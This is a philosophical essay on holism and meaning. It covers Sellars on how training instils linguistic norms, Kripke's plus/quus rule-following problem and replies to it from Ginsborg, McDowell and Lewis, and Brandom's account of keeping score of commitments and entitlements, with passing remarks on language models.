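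Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed the best-known objection to this kind of view in their book *Holism* (1992). If a concept's connections make it the concept it is, and every connection counts, then hardly any two people share a concept. Suppose that John infers from "This tie is red" that it will sell badly, and Jim does not. They would then have different concepts of red. When John calls a tie red and Jim says it isn't, they would not be disagreeing, since each would be using his own concept. John's concept would also change the day a red tie sold well. Learning would be hard to explain too, because a child who can't have the concept of red before green, or green before red, couldn't learn either one first.

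The natural response is that only some connections count. The step from "scarlet" to "red" belongs to the concept, while the step from "red" to "will sell badly" is just something John believes. Fodor and Lepore ask for a principle that separates the two, and W. V. Quine had already persuaded many philosophers that there isn't one. Sellars's own examples show the difficulty. In a town with covered streets, rain does not make the streets wet, but nobody there means something different by "rain". The logician Rudolf Carnap, whose work Sellars was discussing, had raised a related problem, warning that if we turn empirical generalisations into rules of a language, we may often have to alter the language.

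Perhaps people need only similar concepts, not identical ones, to understand each other. John and Jim draw nearly all the same inferences with "red", and that may be enough. Sellars thinks that when we translate the German word "rot" by saying it means red, we convey that "rot" plays the same role in German as "red" plays in English; roles can be more or less alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* also credits him with the first explicit functionalist treatment of thoughts, on which a state counts as a particular thought because of its role among other states.

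Fodor and Lepore answer that similarity brings the original problem back. To say that John and Jim share the link from "scarlet" to "red", we must assume that they share the concept scarlet, and on the holist's account this depends on further links. We could instead start the comparison by noting that both men sort the same ties into the same piles. That seems sensible to me, but it gives their responses to things a larger role in settling whether their concepts match than Sellars wanted.

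His 1962 essay offers material for a stronger reply. He says there that thinking requires common standards, which relate what I think to "what anyone ought to think". On this view, the concept red consists of the inferences that anyone ought to draw, whatever a particular person is inclined to do. John's opinion about sales is up to him, but if he fails to infer "red" from "scarlet", he has made a mistake with the concept he shares with Jim rather than acquired a private one. Similarly, a beginner who has never heard of castling is still playing the same game as her opponent. Sellars allows that the sole survivor of an atomic catastrophe could go on thinking alone, just as one can play chess against oneself.

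This explains how John and Jim can disagree, provided there are common standards for them to share. It helps less with the rain example, because someone still has to say whether the step to wet streets is part of the standard for "rain" or only something that people who know about streets ought to believe. Similarity also returns when we compare languages, because Sellars says in *Inference and Meaning* that "rot" follows rules "analogous to" ours. The reply also leaves open how much of a standard a person must have mastered before it applies to her, as the rules of chess apply to a beginner who plays badly but not to a baby who chews the bishop.

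### Learning by degrees

Sellars's answer to the problem about learning is that the child starts with "piecemeal habits of response", which are something less than concepts. At first she says "green" to grass and to some blue things. Later she stops saying it to blue things, then refuses to call a plain ball both green and blue, and eventually carries a sock to the window to see what colour it is. None of these habits is the concept green when she acquires it, so she can learn each habit without already having the concept. This leaves the problem of how adults can train her in rules that she does not yet grasp.

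The child's gradual learning is consistent with the jump if "jump" means that concepts do not arrive one at a time, each complete before the next one starts. Her grasp of green and her grasp of blue improve together, and each improvement helps with the other. Similarly, shells became money gradually, although no shell became money before all the others. But the child gives no support to the jump if it was a sudden event. She improves month by month, and her parents could not name a day on which she had the whole battery of concepts after having none the day before.

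The first thinkers are harder to explain than the child, who grows up among people who already hold her to common standards. The first thinkers had no such teachers, so their habits and standards would have had to develop together. Sellars's argument does not explain how, but it gives no reason to think that this happened quickly.

If Sellars accepts that having concepts is a matter of degree, he has to give up the strict claim that nobody has any concept of observable properties without having them all. On that claim, a child halfway through learning them has none, and she gains them all at once with some last small habit. This is hard to believe, since the last habit need be no more remarkable than the one before it. It is more reasonable to say that she partly has a small group of concepts. Sellars's words "however sketchy" leave room for this, and so does his remark that the difference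 in level is reducible in the scientific image.

### How large the framework has to be

In his conversation with Jim, John needed the concepts of green and blue as alternatives, the idea that a tie stays the same thing when someone moves it, and some idea of change and what might cause it. He also needed to distinguish the shop from the street and to think of looking as a way of finding out. That is perhaps a dozen concepts. He did not need the concepts of scarlet or wavelength, let alone number or justice. He would need more if he also had to know that his reports were reliable, but that was a condition for knowledge, not for having concepts.

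The dozen also need not be the same for everyone. Each concept requires some others, but it doesn't follow that there are particular concepts every thinker must have, just as every tennis player needs an opponent but there is no one person everyone has to play. The blind woman checks her beliefs about colours by asking people, and John checks his by going outside. Both need a group of judgments that can conflict, and enough else in place to have some way of resolving the conflict.

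This is much less than Davidson required of the dog that had chased a cat up a tree. A dog that barks up one oak, finds no cat and sniffs at the next may have a small framework of its own, or it may only be passing from one habit to another. If it has no concepts, the reason cannot simply be that it lacks most of ours. Sellars would say that the dog does not grasp the contrast between what it thinks and what anyone ought to think. This claim about shared standards needs its own defence, because a thinker could have a network of concepts as large as the one John needed without grasping that contrast.

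## How training can bring behaviour under a rule the learner does not yet grasp

When a child is learning the word "green", adults who already know how to use it correct her by standards she does not yet understand. If learning a language means learning to obey its rules, it is hard to see how she could begin. Sellars starts from this difficulty in *Some Reflections on Language Games*, a 1954 paper that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he expanded in 1963.

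### The regress of learning rules

A child could not learn her first language by learning to obey its rules, although it seems plausible that a language is a system of expressions whose use is subject to rules, and that learning the language is learning to obey them. Anyone who obeys a rule must first understand it, and a rule for using the word "red" is itself a sentence, in a language that has some way of mentioning that word. The child would therefore need a second language in which to understand the rules of her first. That language would have rules of its own, which she could learn to obey only if she had a third language, and so on.

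An English grammar written in English is no use to someone who knows no English yet. Fodor later argued that the child must be born with an inner language. Sellars could not take this view, because he thought children acquire concepts along with the words for them.

The child must also do more than learn to conform to the rules, since she could conform by luck. A competent speaker says "red" because that is how the word works in English. Sellars needed to explain the sense of "because" in which this is true even if she has no rule in mind.

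### How bees dance without a plan

A honeybee that has found clover flies back to the hive and dances. The other bees fly off in a direction that depends on the angle of her dance. Each turn and wiggle has its place in the pattern, but the bee presumably has no concept of the pattern and isn't trying to produce it.

Sellars explains the dance by its history. Some ancestors of today's bees happened to have nervous systems that made them move in roughly this way. The pattern did not yet explain their steps. But colonies with such dancers found more food and left more descendants, so this kind of nervous system spread. Today's bees have it because the dance led earlier bees to food. Each of their steps therefore does occur because of its place in the dance, although no bee has ever had the dance in mind.

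The pattern of the bee's dance helps to explain each step, even though the bee has no plan. A human dancer who works from a diagram also makes each move because of the dance as a whole, but she can check her steps against the diagram. A leaf in the wind has no plan either, and if it happened to trace the same figure, the figure would have nothing to do with why it moved.

Training can do in one lifetime what natural selection does over many generations, as with the parrot and its seeds. Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, uses the bees as an analogy for pattern-governed behaviour, which can come from either selection or training. He adds that such behaviour need not be routine. For example, someone who has learned to count can go on to numbers she has never said before. Saul Kripke later raised the problem of whether any history of training could settle what counts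 as going on correctly.

### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

Children have teachers, unlike bees, whose dance nobody had to intend. Sellars uses this difference to bring in norms. In *Language as thought and as communication*, Sellars (1969) distinguishes ought-to-do's, which are norms for action, from ought-to-be's, which are norms for how things should be. Only an ought-to-do requires that whoever it applies to can understand it. Akagi (2009), in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, reports two of Sellars's examples of ought-to-be's: clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour, and people ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved.

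The example of sympathy is closer to the case of language. A man can decide to send flowers, but he can't decide to feel sympathy, so he can't simply carry out the rule as an instruction. Still, if he feels nothing when his friend's wife dies, his reaction is not what it should be. Sellars thinks perceptual judgments are similar. We can decide to look in the next room, he writes, but we can't decide to judge that there is a burglar in it. Likewise, a woman who looks at a tomato and thinks "This is red" has not chosen to think so, yet her response can be correct or incorrect.

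A piece of chalk falls just as regularly when someone lets go of it. But as Akagi points out, neither people nor natural selection has shaped the chalk to fall, so no ought-to-be applies to it.

An ought-to-be, a rule about how something ought to be, can imply a rule about what somebody else ought to do. If the clock ought to strike on the quarter hour, its owner ought to keep it wound. Sellars imagines trainers reasoning in the same way that because their pupils ought to behave in a certain pattern, they themselves ought to do whatever is likely to produce it. In his words, "Trainees conform to ought-to-be's because trainers obey corresponding ought-to-do's." The rule for "red" can therefore help to explain what a child says even if she has never thought of the rule, because her father had it in mind when he corrected her. She does not need a language in which to understand the rule, so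 the regress does not start.

### One child and the word "red"

Sellars holds that every language needs three types of pattern-governed behaviour. Language entry transitions lead from the world to language, intra-linguistic moves lead from one thing said to another, and language departure transitions lead from language to action. To learn a language, a girl called Nell will have to learn all three.

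At two, Nell says "red" when she sees a red cup and also when she sees an orange one. Her father says "Yes, red!" the first time and "No, that's orange" the second. After some months, she uses the word almost only for red things. O'Shea (2018), in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, states the general form of the standard her father is enforcing: other things being equal, it ought to be that speakers respond to things of a certain kind with the matching thought. Nell is responding to the cup, not inferring that it is red from anything else she believes.

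She also learns which statements can be combined. If she says a ball is red all over and then says it is green all over, her father tells her it can't be both, and in time she stops combining the two. Later she goes from "It's red" to "It isn't green" without help. Sellars thinks that avoiding bad combinations matters far more to meaning than producing good ones. He imagines a man, Tom, who is ready to say, quite seriously, "It is raining and it is not raining". Nobody could then report that Tom had said it was not raining, only that he had made the noises.

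The third type connects what she says with what she does. Nell says "I'll have the red cup" and reaches for the red cup. If she said this every morning but reached for the blue one, her father would begin to doubt that she understood the words.

According to Sellars, in the early months we call Nell's noises words only "by courtesy and anticipation". She is not really saying that the cup is red until she has got the hang of how the word functions.

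The transitions remain pattern-governed after she grows up. Sellars illustrates this with two men. Jones says, "All men are mortal, so no non-mortals are men." Smith reasons that if he is entitled to the first statement he is entitled to the second, that he is entitled to the first, and that he is therefore entitled to the second, stating each as he goes. Both men utter the same two sentences in the same order, but only Jones infers one from the other, while Smith reasons about what he may say. If everyone had to reason like Smith, the regress would return, because Smith also draws a conclusion from premises, in his case about his entitlements, and he would need more reasoning of the same sort to entitle him to that step.

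Gauker (2025), in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, objects that it is hard to say what the rules are for a word such as "dog". We may infer "x is an animal" from "x is a dog", but also from "x is a cat". Perhaps anyone who sees a dog in sunlight may say "That is a dog", but it is unclear whether this covers a fleeting glimpse of a dog that looks like a sheep. And a friendly, furry animal that yelps may not be a dog, since it could be a fox.

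This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to define "dog" by listing its rules. It is less serious for the account of training, because Nell's father can notice that she has called a fox a dog without being able to say what makes something a dog. But then his grasp of the rule is largely an ability to recognise wrong uses, which is less than Sellars suggests when he describes trainers as thinking about how words function.

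### Why a trained rat is not yet a thinker

Philosophers now usually discuss ought-to-be's in connection with language, as Giromini (2023) observes in *Deberes de ser*, but they can apply to many other things. Suppose an experimenter wants a rat to press a lever whenever a light comes on, and rewards it with food for doing so. The rat comes to behave as it ought to because the experimenter acts on a rule, just as Nell does because her father acts on one. A clock strikes on the quarter hour because its designer, maker and keeper have made sure that it does. If this were enough for thinking, the rat would be thinking that the light is on, and the clock would be thinking that it is a quarter past three.

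Nell differs from the rat partly in the patterns she has acquired. The rat has one link, from a light to a movement, while she has many and can contradict herself. But neither of them grasps any standard. Sellars writes that the functioning which gives words their meaning can exist in a beginner "merely at the level of uniformities". So Nell can mean something by "It's red" before she can recognise a mistake. This is hard to reconcile with his 1962 claim that a thinker must be able to measure her own thoughts by standards of correctness. By that test, Nell means something by her words but is not yet thinking. The conflict is smaller if thinking comes in degrees, because she is then already partly a thinker.

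On the 1974 account, the learner still lacks language about language. She begins as someone others train and criticise, and becomes able to train and criticise others, and eventually herself. She does this with the same three transitions, which now concern speech. Nell hears her little brother call the blue cup red, concludes that he has it wrong, and says "No, blue!" Later she catches herself in the same mistake and takes it back. Sellars thinks that people at this level can also devise new standards, as a painter might if she found that "red" covered too many colours for her purposes. He can now keep a version of the thesis that led to the regress. As Akagi reads him, a mature speaker must grasp rules for action, though a beginner need not.

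Sellars warns against picturing language learning as a layer cake, with talk about things at the bottom and talk about words on top. The learner tries out many abilities at once, and they develop together. When Nell corrects her brother, she may be learning both what "blue" excludes and what a mistake is.

A sceptic could object that the child's criticisms of other people's words come from training as much as her first "red" did. She says "No, blue!" partly because adults say such things and were pleased when she said them, so perhaps she has only another trained response and does not grasp a standard. Sellars could answer that grasping a standard consists in noticing wrong uses, including new ones, drawing the consequences and acting on them, with no further act behind this performance.

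If he says this, he avoids the regress, but he must accept that a critic differs from a beginner only in what her patterns of behaviour are about and how they fit together. The account does not limit that achievement to human children, so whether developers could bring a language model to it through feedback depends on the model's behaviour and organisation.

### Who trained the first trainers

Nell's father learned to speak from his parents, and they learned from theirs. If each generation conforms to the rules because an earlier one grasped them, the first people to grasp them had nobody to train them. This regress is less damaging than the original one, which made it impossible for any child to start learning, because a regress of teachers only runs back through history. But it has to stop somewhere, and Sellars's account of parents and pupils does not explain how.

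Sellars' view of the word "ought" may make the problem harder. Klemick, in *Sellars' Metaethical Quasi-Realism*, interprets him as holding that "ought" in moral talk expresses a community's shared intentions. If "ought" works the same way when trainers think about how children ought to speak, the first trainers needed shared intentions about speech, and they could hardly have had those without concepts.

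The bees' dance suggests a solution, since they acquired it without trainers. Suppose that some early humans made a particular call when they saw a snake, and that those who ran when they heard it tended to survive. Adults who ran when there was no snake might have hit the caller out of annoyance, without thinking that the call was incorrect. The young would still have learned to call only when there was a snake. Over many generations, their descendants might have begun to respond to wrong calls as wrong, bit by bit, as a child does. This account is speculative and is not part of Sellars's discussion of training, but it does not require any untrained creature to grasp a rule suddenly.

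The story would also help with a second objection from Gauker, who argues that people could follow a strict set of rules that did them no good. They might apply "dog", "horse" and "pig" to the right animals but infer only "How very nice!" each time, so that the sorting made no difference to anything they did. In 1954 Sellars considered a similar worry from an imagined pragmatist, who complains that treating language as a game with counters overlooks how it helps people find their way around and satisfy their needs. Sellars replied that it is a category mistake to explain the meaning of a sentence by its role in solving problems.

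Gauker finds this unsatisfactory, with good reason, because it does not explain why trainers would insist on one set of patterns rather than another. He adds that Sellars's examples all involve people talking to themselves. In class, Sellars would describe arriving at a mailbox, slapping his forehead and declaring, "I forgot to bring the letters!" The early humans in the story, by contrast, were calling to one another, and their calls spread because they helped the group avoid snakes.

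But the adult who cuffs the caller has no ought-to-be in mind, so it is unclear whether a call without a snake was already a mistake or only a nuisance. If some trainer has to have the rule in mind, as parents do in Sellars's account, there were no mistakes until someone could recognise one. Philosophers such as Millikan, who trace standards to biology, would say the call was already a mistake, because such calls had been useful as warnings of snakes.

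## Why past behaviour does not settle what counts as correct

When early humans called out to warn each other of a snake, they were also calling at a long, thin thing that moved. Suppose one of them now calls at a vine blowing in the wind. The call is a mistake if it means "snake", but not if it means "long, thin thing that moves", and the past calls fit both meanings. Saul Kripke made this kind of problem famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), using an example from arithmetic.

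### Plus and quus

A woman has done many sums, but only with numbers below 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. He agrees that 125 is the sum of the two numbers, but suggests that "plus", as she used it until now, did not mean addition. It meant a different operation, which Kripke calls quaddition, or "quus":

- If x and y are both less than 57, x quus y is x + y.
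- Otherwise, x quus y is 5.

So 12 quus 10 is 22, just as 12 plus 10 is, but 68 quus 57 is 5, while 68 plus 57 is 125. All her past answers were right whichever operation she meant, so they don't settle whether she should now say 125 or 5 if she wants to go on using "plus" as she did before.

She will probably say that she is applying the same rule as always. But as Kripke says in a passage quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, she has given herself only a finite number of examples of the rule, and this sum was not among them. Perhaps she remembers an instruction: to add two numbers, count out a heap of marbles for each, push the heaps together and count the lot. But she has only ever counted small heaps. By "count" she may have meant "quount", which gives the answer 5 whenever one of the heaps pushed together had 57 marbles or more. Kant's problem returns here, because she needs a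 further instruction for how to apply each one.

The sceptic asks which fact made it true that she meant addition. That fact must also show why she should say 125, not just predict that she will. He isn't asking how she can be sure what she meant. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, he assumes that her memory is perfect and her arithmetic flawless, and lets her cite any fact about herself, including what went through her mind. Kripke grants that the suggestion about quus is wild and no doubt false, but if it is false, some fact ought to refute it. If none does, nobody has ever meant one thing rather than another by any word.

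The same kind of example works outside arithmetic. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, imagines a child who calls the same things "green" as we do, except that with spoons she uses the word for the blue ones and not the green ones. Until someone shows her a spoon, she and an ordinary child apply the word to the same things.

### What the woman was disposed to say

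The obvious reply is that the woman's past includes how she was disposed to answer, as well as the answers she gave. Last week she was already disposed to say 125 if anyone asked, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. On this view, to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to answer with the sum.

Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. Her dispositions therefore fit addition no better than they fit an operation that agrees with addition on every sum she could finish and gives 5 for all the rest.

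She is also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose that when she is tired she forgets to carry and says that 68 + 57 is 115. If she means whatever operation matches the answers she is disposed to give, then that operation yields 115 when she is tired, so her answer is correct, and by the same reasoning she could never get a sum wrong.

Defenders of dispositions answer both objections by comparing the woman to salt. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, even though it won't dissolve in saturated water. Likewise, they say, the woman is disposed to give the sum, even though tiredness or very long numbers can prevent her from doing so. Kripke replies that nobody knows what she would say if her brain were big enough for numbers of any length, and that she might go mad. This is not conclusive, since scientists often rely on idealisations just as far from reality. His reply about error is harder to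 answer. To count her tiredness as interfering with addition, rather than as one of the conditions under which she performs some stranger operation, we must already know that she is adding.

Ginsborg is willing to assume that someone can solve the problems of finitude and error. She thinks Kripke's most important objection would remain, which is that a disposition settles only what the woman will say, not what she ought to say. When salt dissolves, we don't say it is doing what it ought to do. Philosophers who deny that meaning is normative aren't persuaded by this objection, but they still face the other two problems, because even if "correct" only means "true", the woman's answer is true only if "plus" stands for addition.

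### What an adding machine computes

The appeal to dispositions might seem stronger for machines, because we can take them apart and see how they work. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind compare mental states with the steps of a computer program. The same step, such as carrying a one in addition, can be a gear turning in one machine and an electrical pulse in another. If there is a plain fact about which program a machine runs, there may also be one about which operation a brain performs.

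Kripke denied, in a long footnote to his book and in a 1984 lecture, that the physical facts about a machine settle which operation it computes. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, sets out the argument from a transcript of the lecture. Every real machine has limited storage, so none can multiply every pair of numbers. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as an operation that gives the product when both numbers are below some N and gives zero otherwise, where N exceeds the number of particles in the visible universe. No machine will ever produce an answer that shows whether it was computing multiplication or nultiplication.

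Machines also break down. Suppose that a calculator shows 5 when someone enters 68 + 57, because a contact sticks. This is a fault if the calculator is an adding machine, but if it is a quadding machine, it is working perfectly and cleaning the contact would introduce a fault. A physicist can establish that the contact sticks and why. But to malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and the physicist's measurements don't include what the calculator is supposed to do. Burgess considers it the most important point in the lecture that a machine malfunctions only when considered as running one program rather than another.

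We rarely notice this, because we know that people built calculators to add. Kripke asks about a machine that fell from the sky. No human designed the brain, and Burgess remarks that even if a god did, we would still need the god to tell us what the brain was for. Developers designed language models and want them to give right answers to sums, so they can call 5 an error. But this shows only that the model is answerable in the sense that others can assess it.

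*Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the usual account of physical computation can meet Kripke's criticisms without being circular. The way a machine is built certainly provides evidence beyond its answers. In a mechanical adder, each wheel pushes its neighbour forward by one when it passes nine, and all the wheels are built alike. An engineer who opened the machine that fell from the sky could see this and work out what would happen if she added more wheels. She would find no part that responds to 57. The machine's construction therefore gives her a reason to regard a slipping gear as an interruption. It helps her less with a calculator whose contact has always stuck, because the contact is as much a part of that machine's construction as anything else.

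### Any run of behaviour fits many regularities

Brandom concludes from cases like these that we can't define a mistake as a departure from what someone regularly does unless something first picks out which regularity counts. Any finite run of behaviour exhibits many regularities, and whatever the person does next will continue some of them and break others.

In an example from Ginsborg, a tester asks a child to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, and the child says 30, 32, 126, 128. The eight numbers are the neighbours of 3, 7, 31 and 127, the first four primes that are one less than a power of two, so the answer follows a rule even though it sounds like nonsense. An online encyclopedia of number sequences listed 637 sequences that contain 2, 4, 6, 8, so a child who says "10" has continued only one of many regularities.

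Feedback doesn't settle what counts as correct either. Suppose a trainer rewards a parrot for saying "green", and everything he shows it happens to be both green and inedible. A normal parrot will go on to say "green" for a green apple, because that is how parrots generalise. This lets us predict what the parrot will say, but it doesn't show that the answer is correct, since the rewards fit "green and inedible" equally well. So when we say that feedback shapes a system towards a standard, something besides the feedback has to determine which standard it is.

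We can ask the parrot's trainer or Nell's father what counts as correct. But Nell's father has corrected only finitely many uses of "red", so a sceptic can ask about him exactly what Kripke's sceptic asked about the woman. Sellars's account of training does not explain what makes the father's rule the one it is and not another.

### Agreement, and understanding without interpretation

Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein an answer that concedes much to the sceptic. On this view, no fact about the woman, taken by herself, makes it the case that she means addition, but people still have good grounds for saying that she does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we may say that someone means green by "green" if we observe that her use agrees with ours in enough cases. Similarly, a teacher says that a boy has learned to add once his answers mostly match her own. If he then says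 that 68 + 57 is 5, and keeps giving such answers, she takes it back.

Kripke points out that a theory defining the right answer as the one most people would give would only be the dispositional theory applied to a group. He does not define the right answer that way.

McDowell thinks that even so the view loses two ordinary assumptions we can't do without, that our understanding of "plus" already settles the answer to a sum nobody has done and that people who agree on an answer could all be wrong. If nothing but our agreement lies behind our judgments, we are only people making the same noises. *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground* describes McDowell as wanting to show that Wittgenstein did not hold that a community's inclinations somehow determine what counts as correct.

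McDowell's own answer begins with Wittgenstein's remark that there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation. Walkers who come to a signpost, for example, see that the path goes left, without first seeing a piece of wood and then choosing how to interpret it. They can do this because they grew up where people use signposts. According to McDowell, the sceptic assumes that whatever the woman had in mind was like a bare piece of wood, which could mean anything until she interpreted it. Her interpretation would then need interpreting too. If we reject that assumption, we can say that she meant addition without having to explain further.

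McDowell's answer blocks the regress but explains very little. Kripke had considered the idea that meaning addition is a basic state, consisting in nothing else, and called it desperate. Ginsborg's objection is more specific. Someone who means addition by "plus" ought to say 125, and she usually will. If meaning is something over and above her dispositions, it is hard to see why what she means is such a good guide to what she does. McDowell's answer also doesn't help us find out whether a particular animal or machine has understood anything.

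### Going on in a way that fits

Ginsborg looks for an answer between the dispositional view and McDowell's. She imagines a girl who has learned to count by twos the way children learn to count by ones, by listening and joining in. The girl gets to 40 and says "42". Someone asks whether she shouldn't have said 43. She can't explain her answer, because she doesn't know what 40 plus 2 is and has never noticed that her numbers are two apart. But she is surprised by the question and insists that 42 comes next.

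According to Ginsborg, the girl takes "42" to fit what she said before, without taking it to follow from any rule. Ginsborg calls this kind of fit primitive normativity. The girl and the parrot both say what they say because of their training and their natural way of generalising from it, but only the girl regards what she says as appropriate. On this account, meaning addition by "plus" consists in being disposed to give the sum and, each time, to regard one's answer as fitting the earlier ones. When the woman forgets to carry and says 115, she makes a mistake because she has not said what she was disposed to regard as fitting.

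The obvious difficulty is that a second girl could say "43" and feel just as certain. Ginsborg denies that the two girls are in the same position. We know, before any theory, that 42 fits and 43 does not, and she holds that the mere possibility of someone who feels otherwise gives us no reason to doubt it. This will not persuade anyone who suspects that 42 seems to fit only because we are built to say it. She also concedes that she can't rule out a simpler description of the first girl, on which the girl has no sense of fit, only something like pleasure at the thought of an adult's approval. *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* instead argues that there is no reason to prefer her view to McDowell's or to Barry Stroud's similar view.

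David Lewis gave a much simpler answer in 1983, which Ginsborg quotes in a footnote. He said that to add is to go on in the same way when the numbers get big, while to quadd is to do something different. Lewis thought that some properties and functions are more natural than others, whatever words people have for them. Addition is more natural than quaddition because it treats 57 like any other number. On his view, when two functions fit a person's behaviour equally well, she means the more natural one.

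Ginsborg objects that the girl must also think that going on in the same way is the appropriate thing to do, and that a sceptic can then ask what she means by "same". This is a fair objection to the idea that the girl follows the rule "Do the same as before". Lewis can answer that addition is more natural than quaddition whether or not she has any such rule in mind. But his answer has another limit, because some ordinary rules have a break in them, as quus does. A ferry company may charge by the metre for vehicles up to six metres long and charge a flat fee for longer ones. A new clerk who has only dealt with cars, and who charges a coach by the metre, has gone on in the most natural way but got the fare wrong. The price list determines the correct fare here, so naturalness can at most determine what is correct when there is nothing like a price list.

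### A castaway and a town that never carries

Suppose a girl has survived alone on an island since before she could talk. She cuts a notch in a post for every coconut she stores. One evening she stores a coconut without cutting a notch. Has she made a mistake?

On Kripke's account, there is no standard for the girl to meet as long as we consider her by herself. He thinks that when we say she is following a rule, we are taking her into our community and applying our own tests to her. So whether she has made a mistake depends on people she has never met. The case is also awkward for McDowell, because he explains understanding by customs in which people bring one another up, and nobody brought her up in any. Ginsborg can say that the girl made a mistake if she takes each notch to belong with a coconut. If she came back, looked puzzled and cut the missing notch, that would be good evidence that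 she does. On Lewis's view, she made a mistake if one notch for each coconut is the most natural pattern that fits what she does, even if she never notices the missing notch.

Suppose everyone in a town learned arithmetic from the same teacher, who never carried. They all say that 28 + 15 is 33 and that 68 + 57 is 115, and they give extra homework to a child who correctly says that 68 + 57 is 125.

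On Kripke's account, nobody in the town has grounds to say that 115 is wrong. We can say so from outside, but that only sets our agreement against theirs. Wright (1984) holds that a whole community is no better off than a single speaker with respect to objective meaning, and that we can recover only a "thinner" notion of correctness. McDowell can say that 115 was wrong all along if the townspeople mean addition, but he does not explain what makes addition the operation they mean. Ginsborg's answer depends on how ingrained the habit is. If 115 would strike them as fitting even when they were rested and attentive, then on her account they mean some other operation, and 115 is the correct answer to it. She could add that they ought, in the primitive sense, to have said 125, but given their past answers, such as 33 for 28 + 15, it is not clear that 125 would fit.

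Suppose a group of people write answers in their exercise books that all fit adding without carrying. Lewis can say that they mean addition and are all making mistakes. Whether he should depends on how much weight he gives to naturalness over their answers, because adding without carrying is also an orderly operation and it fits every sum they have written.

The townspeople's use of numbers with their sheep matters more than the exercise books. A farmer drives 68 sheep into a pen that already holds 57 and writes down 115, but when he counts them he gets 125. He may count again, or suspect a neighbour of losing track of his flock, but if this keeps happening, he and the others will begin to distrust their sums. They can, without outside help, correct a mistake they all made, because they use the same numbers for adding and counting and the results conflict. This is the kind of self-correction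 we expected from Sellars's argument for having many concepts together.

Kripke's sceptic can say that by "count" the farmer means quount. But then he needs a matching account of how the town shares out fodder, pays for sheep by the head and notices when one is missing, and each addition makes his hypothesis more contrived. This doesn't refute him, since he can always invent a deviant rule that agrees with everything the town has ever done. But it gives Lewis, who appeals to naturalness, more reason to favour the ordinary interpretation than a list of sums could. If a creature only ever produced answers to sums, those answers couldn't conflict with anything else it did.

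## Brandom: reasoning as keeping track of commitments and entitlements

The farmer who got 115 by adding and 125 by counting knew that something was wrong, because he could not stand by both numbers. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom builds an account of reasoning on conflicts like this, especially those between people. On his account, people in a conversation keep track of what each has claimed, what follows from it and whether they had a right to claim it. He calls this keeping score, a comparison he takes from David Lewis, who likened a conversation to a baseball game.

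### Commitment, entitlement and incompatibility

A commitment is what a claim binds a speaker to, and an entitlement is the right to make the claim. A man who announces that it will rain on Sunday because he dreamt it has a commitment without an entitlement. His neighbour has read the forecast, so she is entitled to say the same thing, but she isn't committed to it if she hasn't thought about Sunday.

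In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, Brandom argues that people cannot give and ask for reasons without both commitments and entitlements. If a claim never committed anyone to anything further, making it would be idle noise. He allows that someone might have an occasional belief that has no such consequences, such as that cows look goofy, but not that all of a person's beliefs could be like that. If people did not distinguish the claims a speaker is entitled to from the rest, they would have no use for reasons.

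The account uses three relations between claims:

- One claim commits a speaker to another if anyone who makes the first ought to accept the second. "The cloth is red" commits a speaker to "The cloth is coloured".
- One claim entitles a speaker to another if it is a good enough reason for it, even though the second might still be false. "The ticket on the cloth says crimson" entitles a speaker to "The cloth is red", although someone may have mixed up the tickets.
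- Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. "The cloth is red" is incompatible with "The cloth is yellow", if both are about the whole cloth.

Many of these links are material inferences in Sellars's sense. Under this definition of incompatibility, someone can be committed to two incompatible claims, as people who contradict themselves are, but they are entitled to neither until they give one up.

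Brandom also uses incompatibility to define a kind of entailment. Everything incompatible with "The cloth is red", such as its being yellow or green, is also incompatible with "The cloth is scarlet", so "scarlet" entails "red". The reverse does not hold, because "crimson" excludes "scarlet" but not "red". People can respect these relations in how they treat claims before they have words for them. According to *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (Brandom 2018), words such as "if" and "not" let speakers say that one claim follows from another or excludes it. The title of his 1994 book, *Making It Explicit*, refers to this.

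### A conversation in a storeroom

When someone makes a claim, each listener goes through roughly these steps:

1. Add the claim to the speaker's commitments.
2. Add whatever else it commits the speaker to.
3. Check whether any of this is incompatible with the speaker's other commitments.
4. Decide whether the speaker is entitled to the claim.
5. Accept the claim, challenge it or leave it alone.

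At step 4, listeners normally assume that a speaker is entitled to a claim unless they have reason to doubt it. If every claim needed a supporting claim first, nobody could start making claims.

Suppose Ada and Ben are sorting cloth in a theatre storeroom. Ben knows that all the red cloth there runs in the wash, but Ada doesn't. The table shows the score Ben keeps on Ada.

| Move | Ada's commitments | Her entitlement |
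|---|---|---|
| 1. Ada: "This cloth is red." | It is red, it is coloured, it will run in the wash | Ben assumes she has it |
| 2. Ben: "But the lamp in here is red." | The same | Suspended |
| 3. Ada: "The ticket on it says crimson." | The same, and that the ticket says crimson | Restored by the ticket |
| 4. Ben: "Wait, I know that torn corner. I carried this in from the yard today, and it was yellow." | The same | Lost for "red", kept for what the ticket says |
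| 5. Ada: "Oh yes, I saw you. It's yellow." | All of these, and that it is yellow | None for "red" or "yellow" |
| 6. Ada: "So I take back that it's red. It only looks red in here." | It is yellow, it is coloured, it looks red in here, the ticket says crimson | She has it for all four |

Ben's remark about the lamp is compatible with Ada's claim, since red cloth looks red under a red lamp too. But so does yellow cloth, so looking no longer entitles her to say which it is. She is still committed to the claim and has to defend it or withdraw it. She defends it with the ticket, which satisfies Ben until he recognises the cloth and makes a claim incompatible with hers.

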